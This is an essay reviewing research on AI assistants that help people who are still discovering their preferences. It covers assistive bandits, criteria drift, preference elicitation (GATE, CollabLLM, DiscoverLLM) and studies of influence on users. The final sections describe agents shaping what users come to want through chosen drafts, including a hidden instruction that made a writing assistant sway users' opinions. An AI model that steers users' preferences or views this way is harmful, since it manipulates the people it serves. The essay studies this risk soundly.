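The agent could let the café owner try each tone for a while instead of asking which she prefers. Suppose it prints a new menu every week. She requests a tone on Monday, and by Sunday she knows how she felt about that week's menu. She can have a bad week even with a tone that suits her, perhaps because one customer made fun of the grandmother, so she needs several weeks to judge it. Until then, some of her requests are experiments, and an agent that treats them all as statements of what she likes will misread her.

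Research on AI assistance usually assumes that the person already knows what she wants. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for instance, the human knows the objective from the start and only the robot has to work it out. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption.

### The set-up

A *multi-armed bandit* is a standard problem about learning by trial, named after slot machines. Someone repeatedly chooses among several options. Each option gives a random reward that varies around a fixed average, and she learns about that average only by trying the option. If she sticks with what has worked so far, she may miss a better option, but whenever she tries another, she may get a smaller reward.

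The assistive version adds an agent that stands between the person and the options. Each round has three steps:

1. The person requests an option, using what she remembers of earlier payoffs.
2. The agent receives the request and decides which option to use, which need not be the one she requested.
3. The person sees which option the agent used and feels its payoff.

The agent never observes a payoff. It has only the record of her requests and its own choices.

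*Regret* measures how much the pair have lost by not using the best option every time. If μ* is the average payoff of the best option and μₜ is the average payoff of the option used in round t, then

regret after T rounds = (μ* − μ₁) + (μ* − μ₂) + … + (μ* − μ_T)

The formula uses averages, so an unlucky week with the best tone adds nothing to regret. The pair are *consistent* if regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. A total regret of 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000 fits that pattern because regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01, whereas a steady regret of 0.3 per round doesn't fit.

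### Copying her most frequent request

If the owner already knows which tone she likes and only slips occasionally, the agent can simply use the tone she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret then stays below a fixed total, however long the pair continue. With two options, the limit is

(difference in average payoff) / (√f − √(1 − f))²

where f is the share of her requests that name the better option. If the averages differ by 0.3 and she names the better tone 90% of the time, the limit is 0.75, or two and a half weeks with the wrong menu. At 60% it is about 15, or 50 weeks. Someone learning alone in an ordinary bandit can't do this well even though she feels every payoff, because for some payoffs her regret must keep growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

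Copying is consistent whenever the best option is also the one she requests most often. That is a safe assumption if she already knows what she wants, but one bad week can make it false if she is still finding out.

### One bad week

Suppose the owner has had terse menus for years and knows they are always worth 0.5 to her. A chatty menu is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, so it averages 0.8, but she doesn't know that. She is also a *greedy* learner, meaning she always requests whichever kind of menu has the best average so far.

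She tries chatty in week one and gets a reward of 0. Her average for chatty is now 0, so she requests terse in weeks two and three. That makes terse her most frequent request, and the copying agent prints it. She never has another chatty week, so her average for chatty stays at 0 and the pair permanently lose 0.3 a week. There is a 20% chance of starting this way.

Chan and colleagues prove the general point for a bandit with one known and one unknown option. Once a greedy person and an agent that copies her both settle on the known option in the same round, they stay there, and there is a real chance of this happening when the unknown option is better. The agent doesn't cause the loss, since she would have given up on chatty menus without it. But it treats her requests as reflecting a settled taste with occasional slips, which would even out over time, whereas her mistake perpetuates itself.

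The remedy is for the agent to override her now and then. Suppose it prints a chatty menu in every week whose number is a perfect square, and otherwise prints whatever she has requested most often. If she stays with terse when her averages are level, the same bad start could continue like this:

| Week | She requests | The agent prints | Payoff | Her average for chatty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatty | Chatty | 0 | 0 |
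| 2–3 | Terse | Terse | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Terse | Chatty (trial) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5–8 | Terse | Terse | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | Terse | Chatty (trial) | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10–15 | Chatty | Terse | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 16 | Chatty | Chatty (trial) | 1 | 0.75 |
| 17 | Chatty | Chatty | 1 | 0.8 |

From week 10 she asks for the better, chatty tone, but the agent keeps printing terse menus until her chatty requests outnumber the terse ones. This rule is crude, but it shows that the benefit comes from her own learning, since the agent learned only what she had already learned about chatty menus.

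Chan and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind is consistent if the person requests the option with the best average to date more often than any other, even if many of her other choices are random. The agent has to keep trying every option forever, but in a shrinking share of rounds. If it runs these trials in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, they take up 10% of the first 100 rounds and 1% of the first 10,000. The average loss per round from trying bad options therefore shrinks, while her averages approach the true values.

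Continuing for ever is unrealistic for a café. An owner who plans menus weekly gets about 50 rounds a year, and someone who wants a wedding speech gets only one round.

### A poor chooser who is easy to help

Suppose instead that every menu scores either 1 for success or 0 for failure, and that the owner follows a rule called *win-stay, lose-shift*, in which she requests the same tone again after a success and switches after a failure. This rule works poorly. If chatty menus succeed 80% of the time and terse ones 50%, she switches away from chatty after 20% of its weeks and from terse after 50%, so she spends about 29% of her time with the worse tone, no matter how long she continues.

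Yet an agent that knows her rule can work out every payoff from her requests. If last week's menu was chatty and she asks for chatty again, its payoff was 1; if she switches to terse, it was 0. The agent can then apply the best known bandit strategy as if it had observed the payoffs itself. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can do as well as any learner could in the ordinary bandit problem. A greedy owner's requests reveal less, because one bad week after ten good chatty ones won't change what she asks for.

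They also show that her requests must carry at least (1 − f) log₂N − 1 bits of information about which of the N options is best if the agent is to use a wrong option with probability at most f. With 64 designs and an error rate of 10%, that is 4.4 bits, while a "yes" or "no" answer carries at most one bit. She also can't convey a reaction she hasn't had, so an agent that only repeats its current best guess will get too little evidence about the other options.

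### When the agent has the wrong model of the learner

These results assume that the agent knows how the person learns. Chan and colleagues tested that assumption in simulations with four options, each paying 1 or 0, over 50 rounds. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate agent for each of several simulated people, then paired each agent with simulated people other than the one it was trained for. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no help.

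| How the simulated person chooses | Agent trained for this person | Agent trained for someone who already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (a noisy rule meant to resemble human choice) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
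| Gittins index (close to the best possible) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Assuming that a learner already knew what they wanted was worse than giving no help in four cases out of five. Using the right model of the learner helped everyone except the near-perfect learner, who had little to gain. Chan and colleagues attribute that learner's small loss to imperfect training. With help, the win-stay, lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

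A wrong model of how someone learns could be nearly as bad as no model. Only the agent trained for the mostly greedy learner helped her. That agent also helped the other three weak learners, while the agent trained for the near-perfect learner harmed three of the four weak ones. So it may be safer to assume that someone explores too little than that she explores well, though the evidence comes from only a few artificial learners.

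In another version, the agent moved first in each round and either picked an option or let the person pick. Agents trained for a learner first tried the options evenly, then let her choose and observed her choices, and finally kept picking the option they inferred was best. Agents trained for someone who already knows what she wants skipped the first stage.

In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) gave the simulated person a bias against risk. The agent could see which class of reward came up, but not what it was worth to her. Even when the agent knew her bias exactly, it raised her average return only from 81.98 to 84.12 when the risky option was better, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the safe option was better, the agent's help lowered her return from 161.41 to 159.18, because her bias had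 been helping her.

### A test with people

Chan and colleagues did not test real people, which they list as a limitation. The closest experiment with people is an earlier one by an overlapping team. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 online workers play six slot machines for 30 pulls at a time, alone and with four different agents. When playing with an agent, each worker named a machine, saw the agent's suggestion, and then chose freely.

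Workers alone had an average regret of 23, and the best agent alone had 22. Together they did better than either, though Pandya and colleagues' significance tests compare the teams with one another rather than with the agents alone. A better agent didn't always make a better team. One agent that explored too little had a regret of 36 by itself, compared with 23 for a standard algorithm, yet workers did about equally well with both.

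Workers rarely switched to the agent's choice immediately, doing so about once in 30 pulls. But they took fewer than two pulls on average to adopt the best agent's suggestions, while workers on their own took 5.4 pulls to reach the choices it would have suggested. The advice seems to have changed how people explored afterwards.

This supports the idea that an agent can help someone learn, but it doesn't test the assistive bandit. The agents saw every payoff and could not override anyone's choices. The payoffs were also points on a screen, which are much easier to interpret than a person's feelings about a menu over a week.

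### Watching and intervening

Watching a learner can reveal more than watching someone who has finished learning. A person who always orders her favourite dish shows only that it is her favourite, but how soon a learner gives up on an option hints at how bad it was. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal et al., 2021) shows that for some kinds of learner, an observer can work out every option's average payoff from the learner's choices alone. The observer must know how she learns, and the timing reveals nothing if she tries options at random for a fixed period and then commits to one.

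Even then, an observer can't reliably make an accurate estimate for an option the person rarely tries. Guo and colleagues prove that, for any method the observer uses, there are payoffs for which the expected error in that estimate is at least 1/(16√n), where n is the expected number of times the person tries the option. Cutting that minimum to a tenth takes a hundred times as many tries.

More recent results show tighter limits on what an observer can learn. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume only that the learner's regret per round shrinks to zero, and prove that an observer can recover her preferred option but, in general, nothing about the rest. For example, someone who picks the first option every time might value only that option or like all of them equally. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit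 Learner*, try to recover the learner's current beliefs about the options, which may be wrong. Their method becomes unreliable as she settles on one option.

After her bad first week, the café owner requests terse menus every time. She would do the same if chatty menus succeeded 10% of the time instead of 80%, so no analysis of her later requests can show which rate is true. A single trial of a chatty menu can begin to distinguish them, because it gives her something new to react to.

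Offering an option isn't always enough to get it tried. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) describe how a user can keep turning down the best item because she underrates it and, without trying it, never finds out that she is wrong. Their algorithm addresses this by choosing pairs of items for her to compare, but its regret grows faster the more slowly she learns, and if her estimates never settle, it loses a constant amount per round. In an earlier model by the same team, *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021), the system receives only her decision to accept or reject each item. Reducing its chance of picking the wrong favourite from 10% to 1% takes about ten times as many recommendations, compared with about twice as many for a system with access to the payoffs.

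An agent that intervenes can also destroy the evidence it relies on. In *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021), users know that the recommender has information they lack, so they follow it blindly once it is moderately good. Their choices then only repeat its advice, and it stops improving. An agent that prints chatty menus every week would have the same problem if the owner began asking for chatty menus because she expected to get them. It has to leave her some real choices and act on them.

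### Fixed payoffs

Chan and colleagues motivate their model partly by saying that preferences change with experience, but the model keeps preferences fixed. Each option's average payoff stays the same across trials, and only the person's estimate of it changes. Her requests waver and depend on early luck, but like Simonson's shopper with the medium pillow, she is finding out what she was already disposed to like.

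*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) goes further and lets a robot change a simulated person's reward. In one task, she wants to put an object on a particular tray but hasn't noticed that it is too full, so the robot tries to shift her preference to the tray with room. But one could also say, as noted in a footnote in the paper, that only her subgoal changed, not her reward, in which case she wanted a tray with room all along.

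The café owner's preferred tone may instead depend on which menus the agent prints. Suppose she starts out enjoying terse and chatty menus equally, at 0.5, and each week with one tone adds 0.01 to how much she enjoys it. After 30 weeks of terse menus, she enjoys terse at 0.8 and chatty at 0.5. A trial of chatty in week 31 would correctly show that terse now suits her better. If the first 30 weeks had been chatty, a trial of terse would have shown the opposite, also correctly. Regret can't rank these two histories, because it is measured against a best option that stays the same whatever the agent prints.

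## Asking questions and showing drafts

A year of weekly menus is a slow way for the café owner to find out which tone she likes. The agent can speed this up within a single job by asking her a question or showing her a draft. A question takes a few seconds to read and can isolate one feature. A draft is harder to learn from, because if she rejects it, the agent still has to work out whether the tone, the length or the lettering put her off. But she can react to a draft even if she doesn't yet know what she wants and couldn't answer a question about it.

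### Why a question can fail

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of someone who asks a language model for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The draft is formal and feels wrong to him, but he can't say why, so he suggests a unique tone. The model asks what kind, and he isn't sure. The next draft is too emotional, and a toned-down version is too distant. He realises only after several more attempts that he wants to reveal something personal while holding his emotions back. The model's question doesn't help him work this out, but the two drafts he dislikes do, by showing him the extremes he wants to avoid.

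Asking the café owner "What tone would you like?" would probably fail too. If she has a goal but can't put it into words, a better question might help, such as whether the menu should sound like a friend or like a wine list. If she hasn't formed a goal yet, she may pick one of the two because she was asked, and the agent will store that constructed preference as an instruction.

Designers and programmers knew about this problem long before language models. Donald Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) describes professionals who try something, look at the result and revise their idea of the problem. Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross (2001) wrote of the *co-evolution* of problem and solution, in which designers work out what they need by exploring possible designs, each of which can change their view of the need. Fred Brooks argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1987) that clients can't specify exactly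 what a program should do until they have tried some versions of it, and recommended building prototypes early. Barry Boehm summed up these clients' attitude as "I'll know it when I see it".

Boehm's phrase fits both clients whose goals are already formed and clients whose goals aren't. Prototypes help both, so the long success of prototyping doesn't show how many clients are of each kind.

### Criteria that change during grading

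A developer who has a language model process thousands of texts can't read all the outputs, so she writes criteria and lets automatic checks apply them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps her do this. A language model suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and then writes several candidate checks for each. A check is either a short program or an instruction to another language model. Meanwhile the developer marks some outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with her marks.

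Nine practitioners who built products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Most worked on a task in which a model had read 100 tweets, picked out up to three well-known people or things from each, and described them in a sentence. The practitioners' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues named *criteria drift*. Some added a criterion when they saw a new type of bad output, and some also reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two with a "proper noun" criterion, for example, at first failed any output with an entry that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most entries were.

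The practitioners therefore needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to find their criteria. One who had started with the criteria said that everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. But the two who graded first still refined their criteria later. Another practitioner twice graded an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades, so the tool was learning from grades that the practitioner no longer agreed with.

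Practitioners could share a criterion and still mean different things by it. All nine practitioners wanted no hashtags in the output. For one, this meant the model shouldn't list Nike at all if a tweet contained "#Nike". Another was happy to see Nike listed without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hash sign and so suited only the second. The first practitioner had worked out what they meant by the rule only after grading several outputs.

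### Learning from the outputs or giving in to them

A less flattering explanation for criteria drift is that people adjust their standards to whatever the model produces. Someone who keeps finding stray common nouns in the outputs may relax the rule against them without having learned anything about what they wanted. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because the practitioners had adapted them to the outputs they saw. They also note that teachers often revise a marking scheme to reflect common mistakes as they grade.

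This explanation fits loosened criteria better than added ones. A practitioner who adds a criterion after seeing an unexpected fault has made the standard stricter, which is hardly giving in. Going from "all" to "most" makes the model look better, so the suspicion is reasonable there. Two tests could check it, though the EvalGen study ran neither. One is to show the practitioner two similar outputs, one of which contains only proper nouns. If the practitioner still prefers that one, they have only lowered the pass mark. The other is to give comparable practitioners outputs from models of different quality and see whether their criteria end up at different levels.

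A follow-up, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), collected criteria before and after people saw outputs. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had received help from such professionals. Each read a request, such as one for breakfast advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers from different language models and revised their criteria. The researchers again found drift, and the criteria converged in the second round, when everyone wrote about features in the answers.

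People's criteria would converge if they let the outputs set their standards. The criteria would also converge if people learned from the outputs, because everyone working on a request had read the same three answers, and people who spot the same gap will write similar criteria. The experts' first round is more informative. Dietitians set precise limits for sugar, fibre and protein in a breakfast, and experts tended to write criteria like these before seeing any answers. They had a settled standard and could state much of it without a draft. How far someone's criteria drift may therefore depend on how settled they were at the start.

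In *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), 15 practitioners refined criteria for an AI evaluator over 131 evaluations. They made their criteria more specific or more general, and some also changed their own judgements of the outputs. They may have changed their judgements because they noticed a mistake after seeing the evaluator's verdict, or because agreeing with the verdict was easier. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people varied contexts so that their criteria don't become too specific to a few examples.

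Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, treat changing criteria as normal and keep a record of them. In their system, a developer marks a bad output and explains what is wrong with it. A language model then generates similar cases for her to label, and she revises her instructions. Every labelled case stays in a test set, which she uses to check each new version of the instructions. In a controlled study, 16 people wrote more detailed instructions and built larger test sets with the system than with a simpler tool.

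A record like this would also help detect a lowered standard. Suppose the café owner first rejects every draft with more than ten words per dish and later accepts some longer ones. The agent could show her a few of the drafts she rejected at the start. If she now accepts them, her standard has changed. If she rejects them again, she may have been making an exception for the later drafts, or getting tired.

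### Using a language model to ask the questions

Questions do work well for some goals. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people and then predict their judgements. They call the method generative active task elicitation, or GATE, and tested three kinds of question:

- an invented example to judge, such as whether the person would read a particular article on fusion cooking
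- a yes-or-no question, such as whether they enjoy reading about health
- an open question, such as what they do in their free time and why they like it

The 388 participants each worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some answered GPT-4's questions for five minutes. Others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, and for the articles, some labelled existing examples. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that they would say yes to each. If it gave "yes" a probability of 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

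GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than people's own paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also accounted for speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on all three subjects, though the study was too small to establish this for the stolen bread. People generally found that answering questions took no more effort than writing a paragraph, and often took less. The gains were modest, but GPT-4 is now an old model. A current one might ask better questions or make better use of a paragraph.

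On email addresses, the paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information about the person. This could be noise, but some people described rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted "user@domain.edu". That person probably had no objection to university addresses and forgot them when writing the rule. A concrete example corrected the omission, and GATE's first kind of question supplies such examples. Each question of this kind is in effect a very small draft, because the person responds to a candidate instead of describing one.

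GATE aims to minimise a weighted sum of two costs:

α × the person's effort + β × the disagreement between the model's judgements and the person's

The second cost assumes that the person already has judgements for the model to match. Li and colleagues represent these judgements as a function that gives the person's answer to every possible case. As with reward models, this works for the look the café owner wants but not for the tone, because the disagreement between the model's judgements and hers is undefined until she has a view on tone.

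Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after answering GPT-4's questions with the share who did so after writing a paragraph. The shares were similar, so they concluded that the questions had no such effect. This is some reassurance, but the questions could have pushed some people toward yes and others toward no, and these changes could have cancelled out. The comparison group had also just described its preferences, which can change them too.

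### Judging a question by what follows it

Developers usually train language models by rewarding each reply on its own. A question looks poor under that system because it leaves the user with nothing to use yet. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply according to how the rest of the conversation is likely to go. After each candidate reply, a second language model plays the user for a few more turns, and the program scores the conversations that result:

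score of a conversation = success at the task − a penalty for length + a rating for interactivity

The reward for a reply, which Wu and colleagues call a *multiturn-aware reward*, is its average score over these simulated continuations. In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately wrote one that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. CollabLLM asked about such choices first. Without any simulated turns, both replies scored zero, because the ordinary model's program was wrong and CollabLLM hadn't written one yet. When the simulation ran two or three turns ahead, the question scored much higher because the user's answer led to a correct program.

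The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to ask a question. Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of producing a menu the owner likes without asking, a real answer would raise this to 80%, and being asked annoys her as much as a drop of five percentage points in that chance. If she says so when she has no answer, the question is worth asking as long as there is more than a 12.5% chance that she has one. If she instead makes up an answer, and following it gives the agent only a 20% chance of pleasing her, the question is worth asking only if there is at least a 42% chance that she has a real answer.

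CollabLLM's simulated user always has a real answer to the model's questions. In the writing task, it received a summary of an existing magazine article, and the measure of success was how closely the final document resembled that article. If the model asked whether the conclusion should be as lively as the introduction, the article determined the answer. Wu and colleagues write that people sometimes start with an imprecise understanding of their own needs, but in their formal model the goal is hidden and fixed.

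Within that model, the training helped. Wu and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and compared versions trained with their reward to the same model instructed to ask questions. Task success rose by an average of 18.5% across writing, programming and mathematics, though from a low base. In mathematics, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. A language model's ratings of interactivity rose by 46.3%, which is less impressive because a similar rating was part of the reward.

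In the CollabLLM study, 201 online workers also wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with CollabLLM, the untrained model or the instructed model. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. People took longest with the instructed model, and one complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". One CollabLLM user had to repeat information, which was a milder form of the same fault. But another praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", so its questions may sometimes have done more than bring out goals people already had.

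CollabLLM also asked some unnecessary questions. On a separate reading comprehension test, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 10%. Training a model to ask more may not by itself teach it when to ask.

Newer tests by Kim and colleagues gave mixed results. CollabLLM handled ambiguous factual questions better than the untrained model. But when Kim and colleagues recreated CollabLLM's writing task with 50 articles, its documents resembled the originals less than the untrained model's did (0.214 versus 0.239). They were testing a rival system and measured similarity slightly differently, so this is only a reason for caution about CollabLLM.

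### A simulated user who doesn't know yet

Kim and colleagues wanted to train a model to help people who can't answer the questions. They therefore built a simulated user who begins with a few vague wants and becomes aware of more specific ones during the conversation. Each simulated user has one or more trees of wants, with the broadest at the top and more specific ones below. A tree for the café owner's menu might look like this:

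- The descriptions have some character.
  - They feel personal.
    - They mention her grandmother.
      - They do so in no more than a phrase.

At the start she is aware only of the want on the first line. She can discover each want only after the one above it, and she can state only those she has discovered. If the agent asks what kind of character she means, she can't answer. If it asks whether the descriptions should feel personal, she recognises the idea and can ask for it from then on. A draft that feels personal has the same effect. A draft with a whole paragraph about her grandmother would reveal the second and third wants in a single turn, because whenever a reply matches one want, the program also checks the next.

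A reply can also help by coming close. Each want has a threshold, which the program draws at random between 0 and 1, and each near miss counts for 0.25. Suppose the threshold for "no more than a phrase" is 0.6 and the agent shows two drafts that mention the grandmother at different lengths, both too long. Together they count for 0.5, which is below the threshold, but the program then lowers the threshold to 0.1. One more near miss on the next turn exceeds it, and the want becomes *emerging*. The owner can now hint that the descriptions feel a bit long, though she can't yet say what she wants instead. The threshold goes back to 0.6, and she needs more near misses, or one direct hit, before she can state the want plainly. Before a want is emerging, she can say only that something isn't right.

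To build the trees, a language model lists what is distinctive about a finished story, article or drawing, rewrites the list in increasingly general terms, and arranges the resulting wants from general to specific. Each piece produced about 27 wants on average. Crowdworkers checked a sample of 314 links between a want and the one below it. They judged that 86% of the pairs concerned the same aspect of the work, and that the lower want was meaningfully more specific in 85% of those.

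Since the program knows which wants the simulated user has discovered, it can score each reply:

reward = number of wants newly discovered − a penalty for length

The penalty starts at 250 tokens (the word fragments language models write in) and grows by 0.001 per token, up to a maximum of 1. A reply of 650 tokens that reveals two wants scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. Because the penalty never exceeds 1, even a very long reply scores at least 1 if it reveals two wants. This gives the model an incentive to offer several options at once.

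To produce training data, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini each reply at every turn, and instructed only GPT-4.1 to explore options. They continued the conversation with the reply that earned the higher reward. They did this for 500 pieces of work in each of three areas, with about five turns each, and used the results to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, another small open model. The models first learned to imitate the better replies, then learned from pairs of better and worse replies to the same message. For Qwen, a third stage applied reinforcement learning directly to the reward.

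### Results against the baselines

The main measure leaves out wants that either every model or no model revealed. The table shows the percentage of the remaining wants that the simulated users had discovered after five turns. The figures for DiscoverLLM come from the versions with the most training.

| | Stories | Articles | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama, instructed to help users discover what they want | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
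| CollabLLM (based on Llama) | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| DiscoverLLM (based on Llama) | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, instructed in the same way | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| DiscoverLLM (based on Qwen) | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

CollabLLM and the instructed Llama both did worse than plain Llama in all three areas. Kim and colleagues explain that both mainly asked clarifying questions, which the simulated users couldn't answer. The same instruction never hurt Qwen and sometimes helped, because Qwen responded by offering concrete options.

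DiscoverLLM usually did best, but with Llama it made no difference for articles. Articles share conventions that have to be right before anything else matters, and DiscoverLLM kept varying them. Revealing a want also didn't guarantee that the final piece would satisfy it. For stories, the fully trained Llama version revealed more wants than plain Llama, but its final stories satisfied slightly fewer of them (28.4% compared with 30.0%).

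Mixing options with single drafts worked better than showing options at every turn. Kim and colleagues classified each turn in Qwen's story conversations as either offering several options or questions or showing a single draft, then looked at runs of three turns. In plain Qwen, 91% of the runs consisted only of single drafts, so it kept revising one story while the user stayed vague. After the first stage of training alone, 43% of the runs consisted only of options or questions. The version that mixed the two revealed the most wants. This makes sense given the trees, since a user has to accept something fairly general before more specific wants can be revealed.

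### What the simulator takes for granted

The finding about questions follows partly from the design of the simulation. Kim and colleagues set a rule that simulated users can't state a want they haven't discovered, so a model that asks open questions is bound to waste turns. The rule doesn't penalize questions in general, because a question that names the right want works as well as a draft. But the simulation can't show how often real people are unable to state a want until they discover it. Some people can answer an open question, such as what kind of pet they want in a poem, after a moment's thought.

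Kim and colleagues tested whether DiscoverLLM's advantage depended on other details of the simulator. They replaced the language model that played the user with two others, let users attend to all their trees at once, and tripled the value of near misses. The Llama version of DiscoverLLM beat the best alternative by roughly three to four percentage points each time. But none of these changes let users state undiscovered wants. The recreated CollabLLM task is a better check, because its simulated users know what they want from the start. DiscoverLLM came first there too, with a similarity score of 0.274. Showing options therefore seems to help, or at least do no harm, even when users could have answered a question.

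A second assumption, which DiscoverLLM shares with the assistive bandit, is that every want exists before the conversation begins. Kim and colleagues describe DiscoverLLM as helping people "form and discover" what they want, but they acknowledge that the simulator models only discovery. If a simulated café owner's tree came from a terse menu, an agent can't give her a taste for chatty drafts by showing them to her, because her tree has no place for that taste. A real owner with an unformed goal might have been just as happy with one of those drafts. The simulated user is closer to Simonson's shopper with the medium pillow.

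The third assumption is that users never change their minds about what they want. Once a simulated user discovers that she wants a cat in her poem, she keeps wanting one.

### Seventy-five people

Kim and colleagues then recruited 75 people to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three assistants: plain Qwen, Qwen with the instruction, or DiscoverLLM. Each person exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant and then rated the interaction out of ten. The share who gave 8 or higher was 84% for DiscoverLLM, 80% for plain Qwen and 72% for Qwen with the instruction. If the groups were equal in size, these are 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, a difference of one person between DiscoverLLM and plain Qwen. This measure therefore provides very little evidence that people preferred DiscoverLLM to plain Qwen.

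Other results were somewhat more favourable. People using DiscoverLLM were more satisfied at the third message, and the other groups caught up later. The time DiscoverLLM users took also varied less. Some wrote that it had "anticipated what I was thinking". Others found its options overwhelming or "a bit standardised", and one complained that it had removed an idea entirely when asked to adjust it.

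Results from real people and the simulator also differed for the instructed version of Qwen. With simulated users, it did at least as well as plain Qwen in every area. But fewer real people gave it a high rating, and some said it wasted time before getting started. The groups were too small to prove much, but the results suggest that an agent that uncovers more of what a simulated user wants may not please a real one.

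Nobody in the study used CollabLLM, so the evidence that a model trained to ask does worse comes only from simulated users. In Wu and colleagues' own study, people preferred CollabLLM to a model that asked less. Wu and colleagues had participants answer a few questions about their topic before the conversation, to give them a rough idea of what to write, whereas Kim and colleagues deliberately gave no such preparation. Perhaps questions work better for people who have already begun to think about the task, and options for those who haven't. An experimenter could test this by randomly assigning both the preparation and the type of assistant.

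Kim and colleagues used the 75 conversations to check two of their assumptions. A language model flagged conversations that might break them, and the researchers read those. Eleven people had switched back and forth between different aspects of the work, which the simulator doesn't allow for. Only four, or 5.3%, had reversed a preference. One changed from fantasy to a story grounded in reality, and another from free verse to rhyme. The count leaves out any reversals the language model missed. It also leaves out people who asked to explore one of DiscoverLLM's options and then changed to another, because the researchers regarded this as browsing. That is sensible, but some of those people may also have been changing their minds.

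Even if the count is right, it supports only the third assumption. Sessions averaged about 15 minutes, so people had little time to stop liking what they had chosen. More importantly, the check can't show that the wants existed beforehand, and neither can the café owner's retest. If a terse first draft made her like terse descriptions, she could keep refining them without ever reversing a preference.

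## How an agent's drafts shape what the principal comes to want

Suppose the café owner still has no view on tone, and the agent's first draft opens with "Green lentils, bay, shallot". She finds it elegant, cuts a few adjectives from the pudding descriptions and approves the third draft. Suppose instead that the first draft had opened with the paragraph about her grandmother's lentils. She is touched, corrects the name of the village, asks for a story about the fish as well and approves the third draft. Either way, she is sincerely pleased with the menu and would still approve it if retested a week later. If the agent then showed her the other menu, she would reject it as too wordy in the first case and too cold in the second.

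If someone forms a preference by reacting to drafts, whoever chooses the drafts partly shapes that preference. The owner would have approved the other menu just as sincerely, so her approval shows only that this menu fits the taste she ended up with, not that the agent was right to lead her there.

None of this requires a motive. Perhaps undecided owners approve a menu after three rounds if the first draft is terse, but after six if it is chatty, because there is more text to argue about. A developer who rewards quick approval will then train the agent to open with terse drafts. Many cafés will end up with terse menus that their owners really like, though the agent was trained to start with terse drafts only because they are approved faster.

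How worrying this is depends on how strongly first drafts influence what people want. The experiments on arbitrary first numbers gave mixed results, and drafts may work differently from numbers. Two experiments with AI tools are closer to the owner's situation.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept its suggestions word by word or ignore them. A hidden instruction made the assistant argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

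People whose assistant favoured or criticised social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the assistant's view. Convenience explains part of this, since the people who finished fastest leaned furthest towards that view. But the effect remained among those who spent four to six minutes on the task, and on average people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

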